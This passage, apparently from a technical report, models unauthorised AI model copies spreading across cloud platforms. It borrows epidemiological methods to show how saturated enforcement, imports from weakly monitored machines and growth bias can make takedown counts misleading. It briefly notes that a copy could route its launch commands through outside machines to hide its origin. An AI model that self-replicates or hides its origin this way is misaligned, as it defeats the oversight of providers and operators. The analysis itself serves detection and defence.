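Even the growth rate is useful only if an analyst can distinguish it from chance variation. Suppose a provider expects to detect three copies in the first week, the expected number rises by 20 per cent a week, and the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The analyst fits an exponential trend to the counts and tests whether it is rising. At the one-sided 5 per cent level, the test gives a false alarm for one in twenty flat series. With 80 per cent power, it detects four in five growing series.

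Let μ be the expected count in week t, and let t̄ be the average week, weighted by the expected counts. A standard approximation gives the required power once

(ln 1.2)² × Σ μ(t − t̄)² ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.2.

The left side is 4.8 after seven weeks and 7.8 after eight, so eight weeks are enough, with about 50 expected detections in total. The hidden population grows 3.6-fold between the first week and the eighth.

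Smaller or noisier counts lengthen the wait. Weekly counts are overdispersed when they vary more than a Poisson variable would, for instance because one investigation uncovers many copies at once. If their standard deviation is twice the Poisson value, the right side of the condition becomes four times as large.

| Expected detections in week 1 | Scatter of weekly counts | Weeks needed | Growth of the hidden population by then |
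|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Poisson | 8 | 3.6-fold |
| 3 | Twice the Poisson standard deviation | 11 | 6.2-fold |
| 0.3 | Poisson | 14 | 10.7-fold |
| 0.3 | Twice the Poisson standard deviation | 19 | 27-fold |

In the Poisson case, reducing the first week's expected count to a tenth delays detection by only six weeks, because the counts soon grow, but the population triples again in that time. An expected count that starts at 0.3 a week may come from a tiny niche or from a large one that rarely spills over. If the niche is large, its population grows by another factor of ten before the test is likely to detect the growth.

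Faster growth takes less time to detect, but the population multiplies more before detection. With an initial rate of three detections a week, growth of 5 per cent a week takes 19 weeks to detect, by which time the population is 2.4 times its original size. Growth of 50 per cent a week takes five weeks to detect, and the population is then five times its original size.

These waits are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the type shares have already settled and that the analyst runs the test once, on a date chosen in advance. An analyst who repeats the test every week has more chances of a false alarm and so needs stronger evidence each time. The calculation also treats weekly counts as independent, although a population that is large one week tends to be large the next.

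Kvitkovičová and Panaretos (2011), in *Asymptotic Inference for Partially Observed Branching Processes*, deal with that dependence by comparing each count with the one before it and then skipping to the next pair. In one of their simulations, a hidden population of infected individuals started at one and grew by an average of 15 per cent per period, and investigators detected half of the infected. After 30 periods, when the surviving populations averaged nearly 300 individuals, the 95 per cent confidence intervals covered the true growth factor about as often as they should, and a typical interval was 0.29 wide. An interval of that width centred on 1.15 reaches down to about 1.00, so it barely excludes zero growth.

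### The fall after tougher enforcement

In the example, tougher enforcement on governed platforms lowers the count there but barely changes λ. If operators cut the local reproduction number from 0.5 to 0.1, the settled ratio of governed to niche copies drops from 0.0286 to 0.0182. The governed count ends up about 36 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference that about 2.5 generations of growth would make up.

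The operators would start with 286 governed copies, while the niche holds 10,000. Without the change, their next three counts would be about 343, 412 and 494. With it, they would be about 229, 263 and 314. The first report after the change shows a fall of a fifth, and anyone who has just spent money on enforcement will naturally credit the new measures. They would be right, since there are fewer copies in the cloud, but the fall happens only once, and by the third report the count has passed its old level.

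Operators could keep the count flat by tightening a little more each generation, but only for two generations. To hold it at 286, they would have to lower the local number to 0.30 in the first generation and 0.16 in the second. In the third, the niche sends about 288 imports, more than the target, so no local measure can offset them and only blocking the imports would work.

The illusion lasts longer when growth is slow. If each niche copy leaves an average of 1.05 niche copies instead of 1.2, the same improvement lowers the governed count by 42 per cent, and growth takes about eleven generations to make up the drop.

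Tougher enforcement also weakens the trend test. If it begins to affect the counts in the fifth week of the series that starts at three detections a week, the chance that the test finds the growth by the eighth week drops from nearly 90 per cent to under 40, because the step down cancels much of the slope. An analyst who knows the date of the change can allow for a step there and look for the same slope on both sides. This takes more data, but it keeps the analyst from mistaking the fall for a decline in the population.

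### What a flat count can mean

A short, flat series of counts is weak evidence. If detections average three a week for eight weeks with no trend, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level can't exclude growth of up to about 16 per cent a week. Excluding growth of 5 per cent a week takes about 17 such weeks.

When a count stays flat for long enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, several others remain. The most welcome is real control, in which every line of copies dies out wherever it runs. But a controlled population declines to zero without new escapes, so a flat count under real control requires a steady supply of them.

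Such control is also difficult to confirm statistically, because a shrinking population, unlike a growing one, eventually stops producing data. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) notes that inference from a single long record of a shrinking population has received little attention for this reason. Rahimov (2017) shows in *Asymptotic inference for non-supercritical partially observed branching processes* that, for populations that do not grow on average, the ratio of successive detections can still work if there are many individuals at the start. *Statistical inference for partially observed branching processes with immigration* (2017) examines a case closer to a governed platform, in which a partially observed population would shrink without a steady inflow.

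Enforcement may instead be at capacity, or the niche may be full. Both explanations produce a level series without any coincidence.

Falling spillover or falling detection effort can explain flat counts only if it offsets the growth almost exactly. If the niche grows by 20 per cent a week, spillover must drop by a sixth every week to keep imports constant. After ten weeks it would be at 16 per cent of its original rate, and after half a year below 1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the fraction of copies that investigators find. Either explanation is plausible for a month or two, or for longer if growth is slow, but a year of flat counts alongside rapid growth would require a remarkable coincidence.

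Three additional measurements would distinguish between the explanations. Operators can track the queue of suspicious accounts awaiting confirmation. They can also plant harmless test copies on their own platforms and record the share that their monitoring flags. Finally, someone can sample weakly monitored machines twice, some weeks apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

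| Explanation of the flat count | Queue of suspects | Share of test copies flagged | Two samples of weakly monitored machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real control | Steady | Steady | Few copies, no growth |
| Enforcement at capacity | Growing | Steady | Growing |
| Full niche | Steady | Steady | Many copies, no growth |
| Falling spillover | Steady | Steady | Growing |
| Falling detection effort | Steady or shrinking | Falling | Growing |

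Every pair of explanations differs in at least one column. The queue distinguishes enforcement at capacity from the other explanations, and the test copies distinguish falling detection effort from the others. A provider can collect both measurements on its own machines. Only the samples from outside can distinguish real control, a full niche and falling spillover from one another, because in all three cases the provider's staff are keeping up and its monitoring works as well as before.

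## Model studies: takedown counts that stay flat because enforcement is full

Once investigators are working at full capacity, the number of removals depends on the size of the team rather than the number of copies. Simple models show how soon a growing population of copies uses up that capacity and how many copies are then left in place.

### A limit of 50 a week

In the simplest model, removals in any week are the smaller of two numbers:

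removals = min(confirmed reports waiting, enforcement capacity).

Suppose a cloud provider receives ten correct reports of unauthorised copies in week 0, reports grow by 20 per cent a week, and investigators can handle 50 a week.

| Week | New reports | Removals | Reports waiting at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 8 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| 9 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
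| 12 | 89 | 50 | 77 |
| 14 | 128 | 50 | 212 |
| 16 | 185 | 50 | 451 |

The takedown count goes flat in week 9. By the end of week 16, about 450 reports are waiting, which is nine weeks' work for the team. New reports have risen more than threefold over those eight weeks.

From week 9 onwards, the count changes only when the team's capacity changes. If the provider hires enough people to raise capacity by 5 per cent a week, removals rise by 5 per cent a week, whether the copies are doubling or dying out. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) point out in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices* that most methods for estimating a reproduction number assume that a constant fraction of cases is detected and reported. Here, though, removals fall from 100 per cent of new reports in week 8 to 27 per cent in week 16.

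### Handling time

A real enforcement team rarely hits its limit all at once. In *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism* (1959), the ecologist C. S. Holling studied a similar limit in predators, which can't hunt while they are handling their last catch. In one experiment, a blindfolded assistant picked up sandpaper discs from a table.

Dawes and Souza (2013), in *A derivation of Holling's type I, II and III functional responses*, summarise the argument. Let X be the density of prey, T the total time, b the time needed to handle each catch and a the rate of discovery. A predator that catches Y prey has T − bY left for searching, so Y = a(T − bY)X. Solving for Y gives the type II response:

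Y = aTX / (1 + abX).

When prey are scarce, the catch rises in proportion to X. When they are abundant, handling takes up nearly all the time and the catch levels off at T/b, a rate of one prey per handling time. The 50-a-week model has the form of Holling's type I response, which rises in a straight line to a hard cut-off.

Suppose the investigators work a total of 400 hours a week, each removal takes eight hours, and an hour of searching finds one in every thousand copies present. The ceiling is again 50 removals a week.

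| Copies on the platform | Removals a week | Share of copies removed | Share of hours spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 33% | 83% |
| 125 | 25 | 20% | 50% |
| 500 | 40 | 8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 49 | 1% | 2% |

When the number of copies grows from 1,000 to 5,000, weekly removals rise by only about four. Growth on this chart seems to slow gradually, without a sharp bend like the one in week 9, and the slowdown is easy to mistake for the start of success.

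The last column can be used to correct the removal counts. For small changes, the growth rate of removals equals the growth rate of copies multiplied by the share of hours spent searching. If the population grows by 20 per cent from 125 copies, removals rise by about 9 per cent; from 500 copies, they rise by only 3 per cent. An analyst with the team's timesheets could calculate the true growth rate of copies from the growth in removals, at least until the team has almost no time left for searching.

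Capacity may also be much lower than managers think. NIMBioS's *Type II Functional Response*, a teaching page from an American institute for mathematical biology, describes an experiment on stinkbugs that eat beetle larvae. Laboratory data implied a handling time of 0.9 hours per larva, and so a maximum of 15.5 larvae in a 14-hour day. In the field, the stinkbugs attacked an average of two a day, even where larvae were plentiful. A provider that estimates its takedown capacity from drills could similarly overestimate it and wrongly conclude that a flat count is well below the limit.

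### When waiting copies multiply

So far the waiting copies have done nothing. Suppose instead that a governed copy leaves an average of 1.5 successors if nobody removes it, and that investigators remove copies before they multiply. The local reproduction number is then

1.5 × (1 − share removed).

If investigators remove two thirds of the copies on the governed platform, the reproduction number there stays at 0.5, as in the earlier two-platform example. If they remove only a third, it rises to 1. If they remove less than a third, the copies there sustain themselves without any imports.

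A platform with a fixed removal capacity can cross that line without changing its policy. If the investigators can find two thirds of the copies but remove at most 50 a generation, they can remove every copy they find as long as there are no more than 75. At 150 copies, they can remove only a third of the total.

Imports make the line easier to reach. With 30 imports a generation, the count follows

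copies next = 1.5 × (copies now − removals) + 30.

The platform can settle at 60 copies, with 40 removals a generation. A second balance, at 90 copies, is unstable. A population slightly below 90 falls back towards 60, while one slightly above 90 grows without limit. The table compares bursts of 25 and 35 extra imports, each added to the settled population of 60.

| Generation | Copies after the smaller burst | Removals | Copies after the larger burst | Removals |
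|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| 1 | 83 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| 2 | 79 | 50 | 101 | 50 |
| 3 | 73 | 49 | 107 | 50 |
| 4 | 67 | 44 | 115 | 50 |
| 6 | 62 | 41 | 147 | 50 |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | 218 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 378 | 50 |

For three generations the removal counts are identical, although one platform is recovering and the other is on its way to being overrun.

A lapse in enforcement can have the same effect as a burst. If the team does nothing for one generation, the 60 copies become 120, which is past the tipping point. With only 15 imports a generation, the platform would normally hold 30 copies. The lapse would raise that to 60, and the team could still recover. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* reports a similar result for epidemics, where tracing that controlled an outbreak before an interruption regains control afterwards if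 cases stayed below the tracers' capacity in the meantime.

The two balances move closer together as imports rise, and they meet at 75 copies when imports reach 37.5 a generation. Above that rate, the number of copies on the platform has no stable level. If one niche copy in fifty starts a governed copy each generation, as in the earlier example, a niche of about 1,900 copies is large enough to produce that many imports. A team of fixed size facing a growing niche will therefore eventually fail, even if it makes no mistakes.

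This gives import controls a value they lack when enforcement has no limit. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* makes the equivalent argument about travel. Effective contact tracing with unlimited capacity prevents an epidemic with or without travel restrictions, but when capacity is limited, restrictions affect the chance that tracing is overloaded. The paper's model uses tracing only for imported cases, and its extension to domestic spread is a conjecture.

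In the two-platform example, cutting the governed average from 0.5 to zero barely affected λ, because the niche grew so much faster and enforcement on governed platforms can't slow it. But when enforcement is overloaded and removals become a negligible share of the copies, the governed average climbs towards 1.5, above the niche's 1.2. λ then rises from about 1.20 to about 1.50, so failed enforcement can make the whole population grow faster than the niche does.

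Research on crime has found similar tipping points that arise from deterrence. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) finds that a small enforcement effort is enough to deter isolated offenders when most people comply, but not when most people offend and enforcers are overstretched. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) adds that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the total amount of punishment by tipping a population into compliance. This mechanism requires offenders to weigh the risk, which may be truer of people who launch AI copies than of the copies themselves. The numbers above lead to the same paradox without deterrence, with 40 removals a generation on the platform under control and 50 on the one out of control.

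### Contact tracing with a cap

*The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) models COVID-19 under limited capacity and a steady inflow of cases, in a country of 80 million people, using Germany as its example. Infected people start in a hidden pool, where each infects 1.8 others on average, and 15 infections arrive from outside every day. One in ten people with symptoms gets tested each day, except for those who avoid tests. Those who test positive move to a traced pool and isolate, and so do two thirds of the people they infected. Isolation is imperfect, and some new infections leak from the traced pool back into the hidden one.

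Tracers can handle at most 300 infected contacts a day. As in the 50-a-week model, the number traced is the smaller of this limit and the number of contacts available to find. The system reaches the limit when health authorities observe about 718 new cases a day.

Below the limit, testing and tracing contain the outbreak as long as the reproduction number in the hidden pool stays under about 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.42 to 2.70). Observed cases then settle at a constant level, and the observed reproduction number settles at one. The supplement to the preprint *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020) shows that this level is proportional to the inflow of cases. The flat series in this study therefore comes from a system that contains the outbreak while new cases keep arriving.

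Contreras and colleagues then simulated a surge of 4,000 hidden infections, most of them within a week, to imitate holidaymakers coming home. The default system contained the surge, but a system that reached its tracing limit at 470 observed cases a day did not, and the outbreak accelerated. Smaller surges could also overwhelm the system if they recurred. A single surge of 3,331 infections was manageable, but the system failed after the second surge when they came every six weeks, and after the third when they came every three months.

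A slow change in behaviour could also push cases past the tracing limit. When Contreras and colleagues raised the hidden reproduction number from 1.8 to 2.0, cases rose slowly for about 100 days until they reached the limit, then rose steeply. Anyone who looked for the cause around day 100 would have missed it, because the change had begun more than three months earlier.

In this model, however, observed cases rise faster when tracers are overwhelmed. Only tracing has a cap, and people with symptoms are still tested at the same rate, so the growing epidemic still shows in the figures. Lamata-Otín, Reyna-Lara and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in *Collapse transition in epidemic spreading subject to detection with limited resources*. In their model, each infected person's chance of detection falls exponentially once the infected share of the population passes a threshold. With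 the threshold at 7 per cent, the detected population shrank while infections accelerated. After infections had peaked and fallen back below the threshold, the detected population grew to a second peak.

When enforcement is overloaded, the trend in takedown counts depends on which part of the work is at capacity. If a cloud provider suspends suspicious accounts automatically and only the staff who trace linked accounts are at capacity, the count should keep rising. If every removal needs an investigator, the count goes flat. It may even fall if investigators lose more and more of their time to sorting the queue.

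In *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic among ten million people with at most 1,000 tests a day. Testing and tracing stopped outbreaks with a basic reproduction number below about 2.5, but just above that value containment failed and about half the population eventually caught the disease. The researchers warn that the accelerating spread would be difficult to observe directly, because test results no longer reflect the actual number of infections once testing is overwhelmed.

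### Japan's straight line

Real case counts are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true number of infections. Omori, Mizumoto and Chowell (2020), in *Changes in testing rates could mask the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) growth*, looked for signs that testing had reached capacity in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. If laboratories can confirm only a fixed number of cases a day, the cumulative total rises in a straight line even while the epidemic grows exponentially. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to reported cases in a moving two-week window, and compared the two using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

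Italy's total of confirmed COVID-19 cases grew exponentially throughout the period. Japan's grew linearly until 5 March 2020, the day after the number of tests jumped. Omori and colleagues suggest that Japan's growth was linear because cases had exceeded testing capacity, not because the risk of infection was constant. They note that hospitalised and severe cases, which depend less on the supply of tests, showed signs of exponential growth.

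The evidence fits saturation but does not establish it. Omori and colleagues list three other possible causes of linear growth: laboratories may have tested mainly the most suspicious samples, containment measures may have slowed the disease, or it may have spread in sporadic clusters. The severe cases are also a weaker check than they first appear, because they too grew linearly after a brief exponential phase. Hokkaido University's press summary of the work, *Growth rate of the COVID-19 pandemic may be obscured*, states more confidently that a fourfold increase in testing revealed the true extent of the spread. But extra tests would also have found more cases if the epidemic had been steady and many infections had gone undetected.

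### Records that expose a full team

A provider has better data than Japan's health ministry had, because it keeps records of its own investigations. The most direct is the backlog. Every report either leads to a removal or joins the queue, so

new reports = removals + increase in the backlog.

In the 50-a-week model, the backlog grows by 104 in week 15 and 135 in week 16. Adding the 50 weekly takedowns to each figure gives 154 and 185, an increase of 20 per cent that the flat takedown count does not show.

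The sum is wrong when the queue doesn't track the number of copies. Ten complaints about one copy, or a new alarm that reacts to harmless software, will lengthen the queue even if the number of copies stays the same. A manager who closes every report older than a month will shorten it without removing any copies. If the monitoring software can scan only a tenth of accounts each week, an uncounted backlog can also build up in accounts it has not reached, even while the investigators' queue is empty.

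The age of a copy at removal is another indicator, since waiting makes copies older, but it lags. If the team in the example handles reports in order of arrival, the copies it removes in week 16 have waited two to three weeks, but a copy reported at the end of that week will wait nine weeks. If the team takes the newest reports first, the age at removal stays low and the oldest copies may run indefinitely.

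Growth itself tends to lower the average age at removal, because most members of a fast-growing population are young. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* uses a related fact to estimate epidemic growth from the viral loads of people sampled at random, since changes in testing policy can distort estimates from case counts. On a cloud, younger copies could offset longer waits and leave the average age at removal steady. Recording the time from a copy's start to its report separately from the time from report to removal avoids this, and only the second time measures the queue.

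Investigators can also track how many inspections find a real copy. Suppose a false alarm takes one hour to dismiss, a real copy takes eight hours to confirm and remove, and the team again has 400 hours a week.

| Share of inspected reports that are real | Inspections a week | Removals a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 235 | 24 |
| 50% | 89 | 44 |
| 90% | 55 | 49 |

Between the last two rows, real copies go from being as common as false alarms to nine times as common. Removals rise by only about a tenth, but inspections fall by more than a third and the success rate nearly doubles. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* describes a similar pattern in New York State in March 2020, where the number of tests rose steadily and the positive share rose with it, to more than 70 per cent.

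*Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* gives the growth rate of the positive fraction as the growth rate of cases minus the growth rate of tests. That difference tracks the epidemic only if testers keep choosing people in the same way. Similarly, an investigator who learns to recognise good leads will find more copies per inspection in a steady population, and a team that extends its checks to less suspicious accounts will find fewer even as copies multiply. There is no standard correction for such changes in selection. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* found that cases grew less than proportionally with testing from week to week, but at least proportionally from month to month in an average country.

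Finally, a provider can add inspectors for a short time and see whether removals rise. In the 50-a-week model, doubling capacity to 100 in week 17 doubles removals at once. If the team had been keeping up with a steady 50 reports a week, the extra inspectors would have had nothing to remove.

A jump in removals shows that copies were waiting to be removed. It does not show that their number was growing, because a backlog of old reports from a single incident would produce the same jump. The two cases can be told apart by whether the backlog shrinks. A backlog of 450 old reports would shrink by 50 a week during the surge, but in the example the backlog grows by another 122 in week 17 despite the doubled team. If removals stay flat, the borrowed inspectors may be slow because they are new to the work, or the copies may be in places that the provider's tools do not cover.

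A surge in removals is also a remedy, and it takes far fewer extra removals if it comes early. After the larger burst in the earlier table, 56 removals instead of 50 in generation 0 would have put the platform back below its tipping point. By generation 8, with 218 copies, investigators would have to remove about 145, 93 and 66 in three successive generations. Removals would then fall gradually to 40 a generation, compared with the 50 that the overloaded team had reported before the surge, so a manager who judged the team by its removals would see its output drop by a fifth.

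## Statistical estimation: separating imported copies from local replication

The number of copies on a cloud can stay steady when local control is strong but many copies are imported, or when control is weak but few are imported, as in the earlier example of two clouds with ten copies each. Faster removal reduces the number of local successors, but addressing imports requires tighter identity checks and a search for their source. A provider that can't distinguish imports from local replication may spend money on controls that already work well while the source keeps growing.

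Malaria programmes have the same problem. *How absolute is zero?* defines endemic transmission as infection that would persist even if all importation stopped, and raises the question of how to distinguish it from a high rate of importation. In *The impact of reactive case detection on malaria transmission in Zanzibar*, Das, Hetzel and colleagues found that existing measures on the island of Unguja were strong enough to eliminate malaria if no more cases arrived from elsewhere. They expected better local surveillance to help a little and removing most imported cases to help most. They could not have learned this from the case trend alone. Chong, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transmissibility of coronavirus disease 2019 in Chinese cities with different dynamics* that places with similar trends can have different local transmission if they receive different numbers of imported cases.

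### The share of cases with an outside source

Let R be the local reproduction number on a governed platform. One import leaves R local successors on average, those leave R², and so on. If R is below one, the chain that the import starts eventually contains an average of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

copies, including the import itself. Each chain contains exactly one import, so when the inflow is steady, imports make up a share 1 − R of all copies. Therefore

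R = 1 − import share.

Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, developed this estimator for infections that people catch from animals. It works at any detection rate as long as every case has the same chance of detection, so a provider that finds only one copy in ten could still use it.

That condition fails if finding one case prompts a search for related ones. Cauchemez and colleagues give an example in which R is 0.7, routine surveillance detects 1 per cent of cases, and each detection leads investigators to the whole cluster. The clusters they find contain 18.3 cases on average, compared with 3.3 for all clusters, because larger clusters are more likely to be detected. This makes the infection look more transmissible than it is. Cauchemez and colleagues therefore use only the first case that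 surveillance detects in each cluster. If detection is rare, one minus the share of imports among these first cases is close to R; otherwise it is a lower bound on R.

They applied the method to 27 clusters of pig influenza that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated between December 2005 and December 2011. Investigators generally attributed a case to pigs if the patient had been near pigs in the four days before falling ill. For a new variant of the H3N2 virus, the first patient in three of six clusters caught it from pigs, so R was about 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval that started at 0.2 and, under some assumptions, extended above one. For the other variants, the first patient in 17 of 21 clusters caught it from pigs, so R was about 0.2, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4. With only six clusters of the new variant, the difference could have been due to chance.

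The detected cases must also be representative. In the summer of 2012, the CDC asked doctors to test ill people who had recently been near pigs. This made those patients more likely to be tested, so Cauchemez and colleagues could not use that year's data. A cloud provider would create the same bias if it installed a new alarm for stolen keys, because the alarm would catch more imported copies and local control would appear to improve.

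If investigators find each copy independently of the others and can tell which chain it belongs to, the method also gives the detection rate. Suppose R is 0.5 and the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. Half of all detected copies are imports, whatever the detection rate. Among the first copies detected in each chain, the import share is about 50 per cent if investigators find hardly any copies, 57 per cent if they find a tenth and 79 per cent if they find half. Investigators can therefore estimate the detection rate from the gap between the two shares, which is very hard to do from weekly totals alone.

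*Measuring the path toward malaria elimination* (Churcher et al., 2014) applied the same reasoning to malaria. As Thomas Churcher explains to Davenport in *Researchers call for new evaluation methods to assess malaria programmes*, a country can conclude that malaria is no longer endemic if more than a certain share of its cases are imported. The required share depends on the number of cases, to allow for chance.

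Reported malaria cases in Swaziland rose from 143 in 2010 to 377 in 2011. The imported share also rose, from 36 to 45 per cent, so the simple estimate of R fell from 0.64 to 0.55. In 2012 there were 229 cases, two thirds of them imported, which gives an estimate of 0.33. Churcher's team concluded that malaria was probably no longer endemic in 2011, even though the rise in cases that year made the programme look as if it was failing.

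### The sizes of transmission chains

The same average chain length, 1/(1 − R), gives a second way to estimate R. If the average chain contains m cases, R = 1 − 1/m. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) applied this to monkeypox cases in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) from 1980 to 1984. There were 209 cases in 147 chains, an average of 1.42, which gives an R of 0.30 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Data on who infected whom gave the same estimate and interval, but such data take much more work to collect.

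When the chains are complete, this estimator equals one minus the import share. Each of the 147 chains began with one infection from an animal, so people caused the other 62 of the 209 cases, or 0.30. But chain sizes also contain information about how unevenly the infection spreads. In the monkeypox data, most people infected nobody and a few infected several others.

That unevenness affects how long a chain must be to cause alarm. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculated that the largest of 100 monkeypox chains would have fewer than 17 cases with 95 per cent probability, and fewer than 31 with 99.9 per cent probability. When they assumed that people spread the infection more evenly, the limits dropped to 10 and 16, which would raise many false alarms. A cloud provider could set a similar limit and check its controls whenever a single local chain exceeded it.

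Separate chains are easy to merge by mistake. The 147 monkeypox chains formed only 125 clusters, because in 19 clusters more than one person had caught the virus from an animal. Treating each cluster as a single chain gives an average of 1.67 cases and an R of 0.40. A provider would make the same error if five niche copies entered through the same stolen account and investigators recorded one import with four successors.

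Missed cases can bias the estimate of R either way. If surveillance misses cases at random, chains look too short and R too low. If it misses whole chains but investigates every chain it finds thoroughly, R looks too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the estimate remains reliable when surveillance catches at least 80 per cent of cases.

*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* compares three estimates of R for 153 outbreaks from 2014 to 2016. The import share gave 0.79, outbreak sizes gave 0.83, and the number of generations before each outbreak ended gave 0.76. Their agreement is more reassuring about the arithmetic than about the data, since all three depend on the same outbreak records and 29 of the outbreaks had no known source.

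### The bias that growth causes

Both formulas assume that chains have had time to finish. When imports are increasing, many chains are still young, so the import share is higher than under a steady inflow.

In the earlier two-platform example, with 10,000 niche copies and 286 governed ones, suppose operators remove every governed copy within a generation, so that all the copies they count are new. In the next generation, the 286 copies leave 143 local successors and the niche adds 200 imports, for a total of 343. Imports make up 58 per cent of these, so estimating the local number as one minus the import share gives 0.42. The true local number is 0.5, because 286 copies left 143 successors.

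The simple estimate is too low because it compares the local successors with the whole of their own generation, which is larger than their parents' generation by a factor of λ. In symbols,

local share = R × (copies last generation) / (copies this generation) = R/λ,

and therefore

R = λ × (1 − import share).

In the example, 1.2003 × 0.4166 is 0.5. If the provider traced the parents of 100 randomly chosen copies and knew λ, the 95 per cent interval for this estimate would run from roughly 0.38 to 0.62, or somewhat wider because copies from the same chain are not independent.

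The bias increases with the growth rate. The last column shows the import share above which the platform's operators can conclude that R is below one, ignoring random variation.

| Growth per generation | Import share if R is 0.5 | One minus the import share | Import share needed for R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | Any above 0% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.42 | Above 17% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.33 | Above 33% |
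| 100% | 75% | 0.25 | Above 50% |

If the population doubles every generation and 40 per cent of new copies on the governed platform are imports, the simple formula gives a reassuring reproduction number of 0.6. The true number is 1.2, so copies on the platform would keep multiplying even if imports stopped.

The uncorrected formula can't produce an R above one in such a case, because it estimates R as a share of cases. Cauchemez and colleagues ran into this limit when studying cholera in the Dominican Republic, where only three of 59 confirmed cases in 2010 had a link to the epidemic in Haiti. The formula gives an R of 0.95, but they concluded only that R was close to one or above it.

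A provider can avoid the correction by dividing this generation's local successors by last generation's total. *Estimation of local time-varying reproduction numbers in noisy surveillance data* (Li, Bulekova and colleagues, 2022) uses a general form of this definition, dividing new local cases by earlier local and imported cases, weighted by the usual delay between one case and the next. The delay matters because λ is the growth per generation. If a generation lasts three days, growth of 20 per cent per generation is 53 per cent a week, and an analyst who used the weekly figure would get an R of 0.64 instead of 0.5.

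The bias also affects chain sizes. In the growing example, the ratio of all copies so far to all imports so far approaches 1.71, although finished chains average two copies, so the formula again gives 0.42. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts its calculation for chains that were still running when counting stopped. A provider could instead follow all the chains started by one generation of imports until they end. This is quick if R is 0.5, but if R is 0.9, the chains average only about 69 per cent of their final size after ten generations.

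Swaziland's figures for 2011 may contain some of this bias. If malaria went through six generations that year (an illustrative number) and cases rose steadily, they grew by about 17 per cent per generation. The corrected R for 2011 would then be about 0.65 instead of 0.55, about the same as the uncorrected 0.64 for 2010. It would still be well below one, so the finding that malaria was no longer endemic is better supported than the claim that control had improved.

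An analyst who ignores imports altogether makes a larger error in the other direction. Once growth settles, the governed count rises by a factor of λ, so the apparent reproduction number in the example is 1.2. The provider then seems to have lost control, no matter how well it removes local successors.

Before each type's share of the total settles, even growth in the total count can mislead. In *Estimates of the reproduction ratio from epidemic surveillance may be biased* (2023), Birello, Re Fiorentin and colleagues simulated a COVID-like epidemic in France that started with 100 infections spread across the country in proportion to population. For the first month, case counts gave a reproduction number below one, though the true number was well above one. The estimate took two months to reach the true value.

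### The import series follows the niche

The number of imports equals the number of niche copies one generation earlier multiplied by the spillover rate. If the spillover and detection rates stay constant, detected imports grow as fast as the niche. This is true both before the type shares settle and after operators tighten local controls, two periods when the total count on governed platforms can be badly misleading.

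When operators in the earlier example cut the local number from 0.5 to 0.1, the governed total fell by a fifth before it rose. Imports grew by 20 per cent in each of the same three generations, from 167 to 200, 240 and 288, so the analyst has no sudden change in imports to correct for.

Imports also give an earlier warning in the example that starts with 1,000 governed copies and ten in the niche. Between generations 5 and 10, the expected total on governed platforms falls from 33 to five, while expected imports rise from 1.0 to 2.5 a generation. However, only about twelve imports arrive in the first ten generations, which is enough to show that an outside source exists but too few to measure its growth precisely.

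Better identity checks can make the import series fall while the niche keeps growing. If a provider blocks half of all outside attempts to start copies, imports halve. Recording blocked attempts along with successful ones avoids this, as long as investigators can recognise the blocked ones. Estimating the niche's size from the import series also requires knowing the spillover rate, just as epidemiologists who estimate a foreign outbreak from exported cases need to know how many people travel.

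### What would identify a parent

Each of these estimates requires investigators to decide where a copy came from. Several kinds of record could help, but each has its own weakness.

| Record | What investigators could learn | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Launch log | Which account or machine gave the command to start the copy | A niche copy that uses a stolen key appears under the key owner's name |
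| Account and payment records | Which copies share a card, phone number or recovery address | Relatives share details, but the details don't show which copy came first |
| Weight fingerprint | Which model the copy runs | All unmodified copies of a model have the same fingerprint |
| Inherited configuration or notes | The parent's address, passwords or instructions | Siblings inherit the same files, and a copy can change or delete them |

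Launch logs are the most direct evidence because they record the command that started a copy. They are most useful when combined with the provider's list of unauthorised copies. A new copy is probably local if the command came from a machine where investigators had already found a copy, and probably imported if it came from an outside address, unless a governed copy routed the command through an outside machine to hide its origin.

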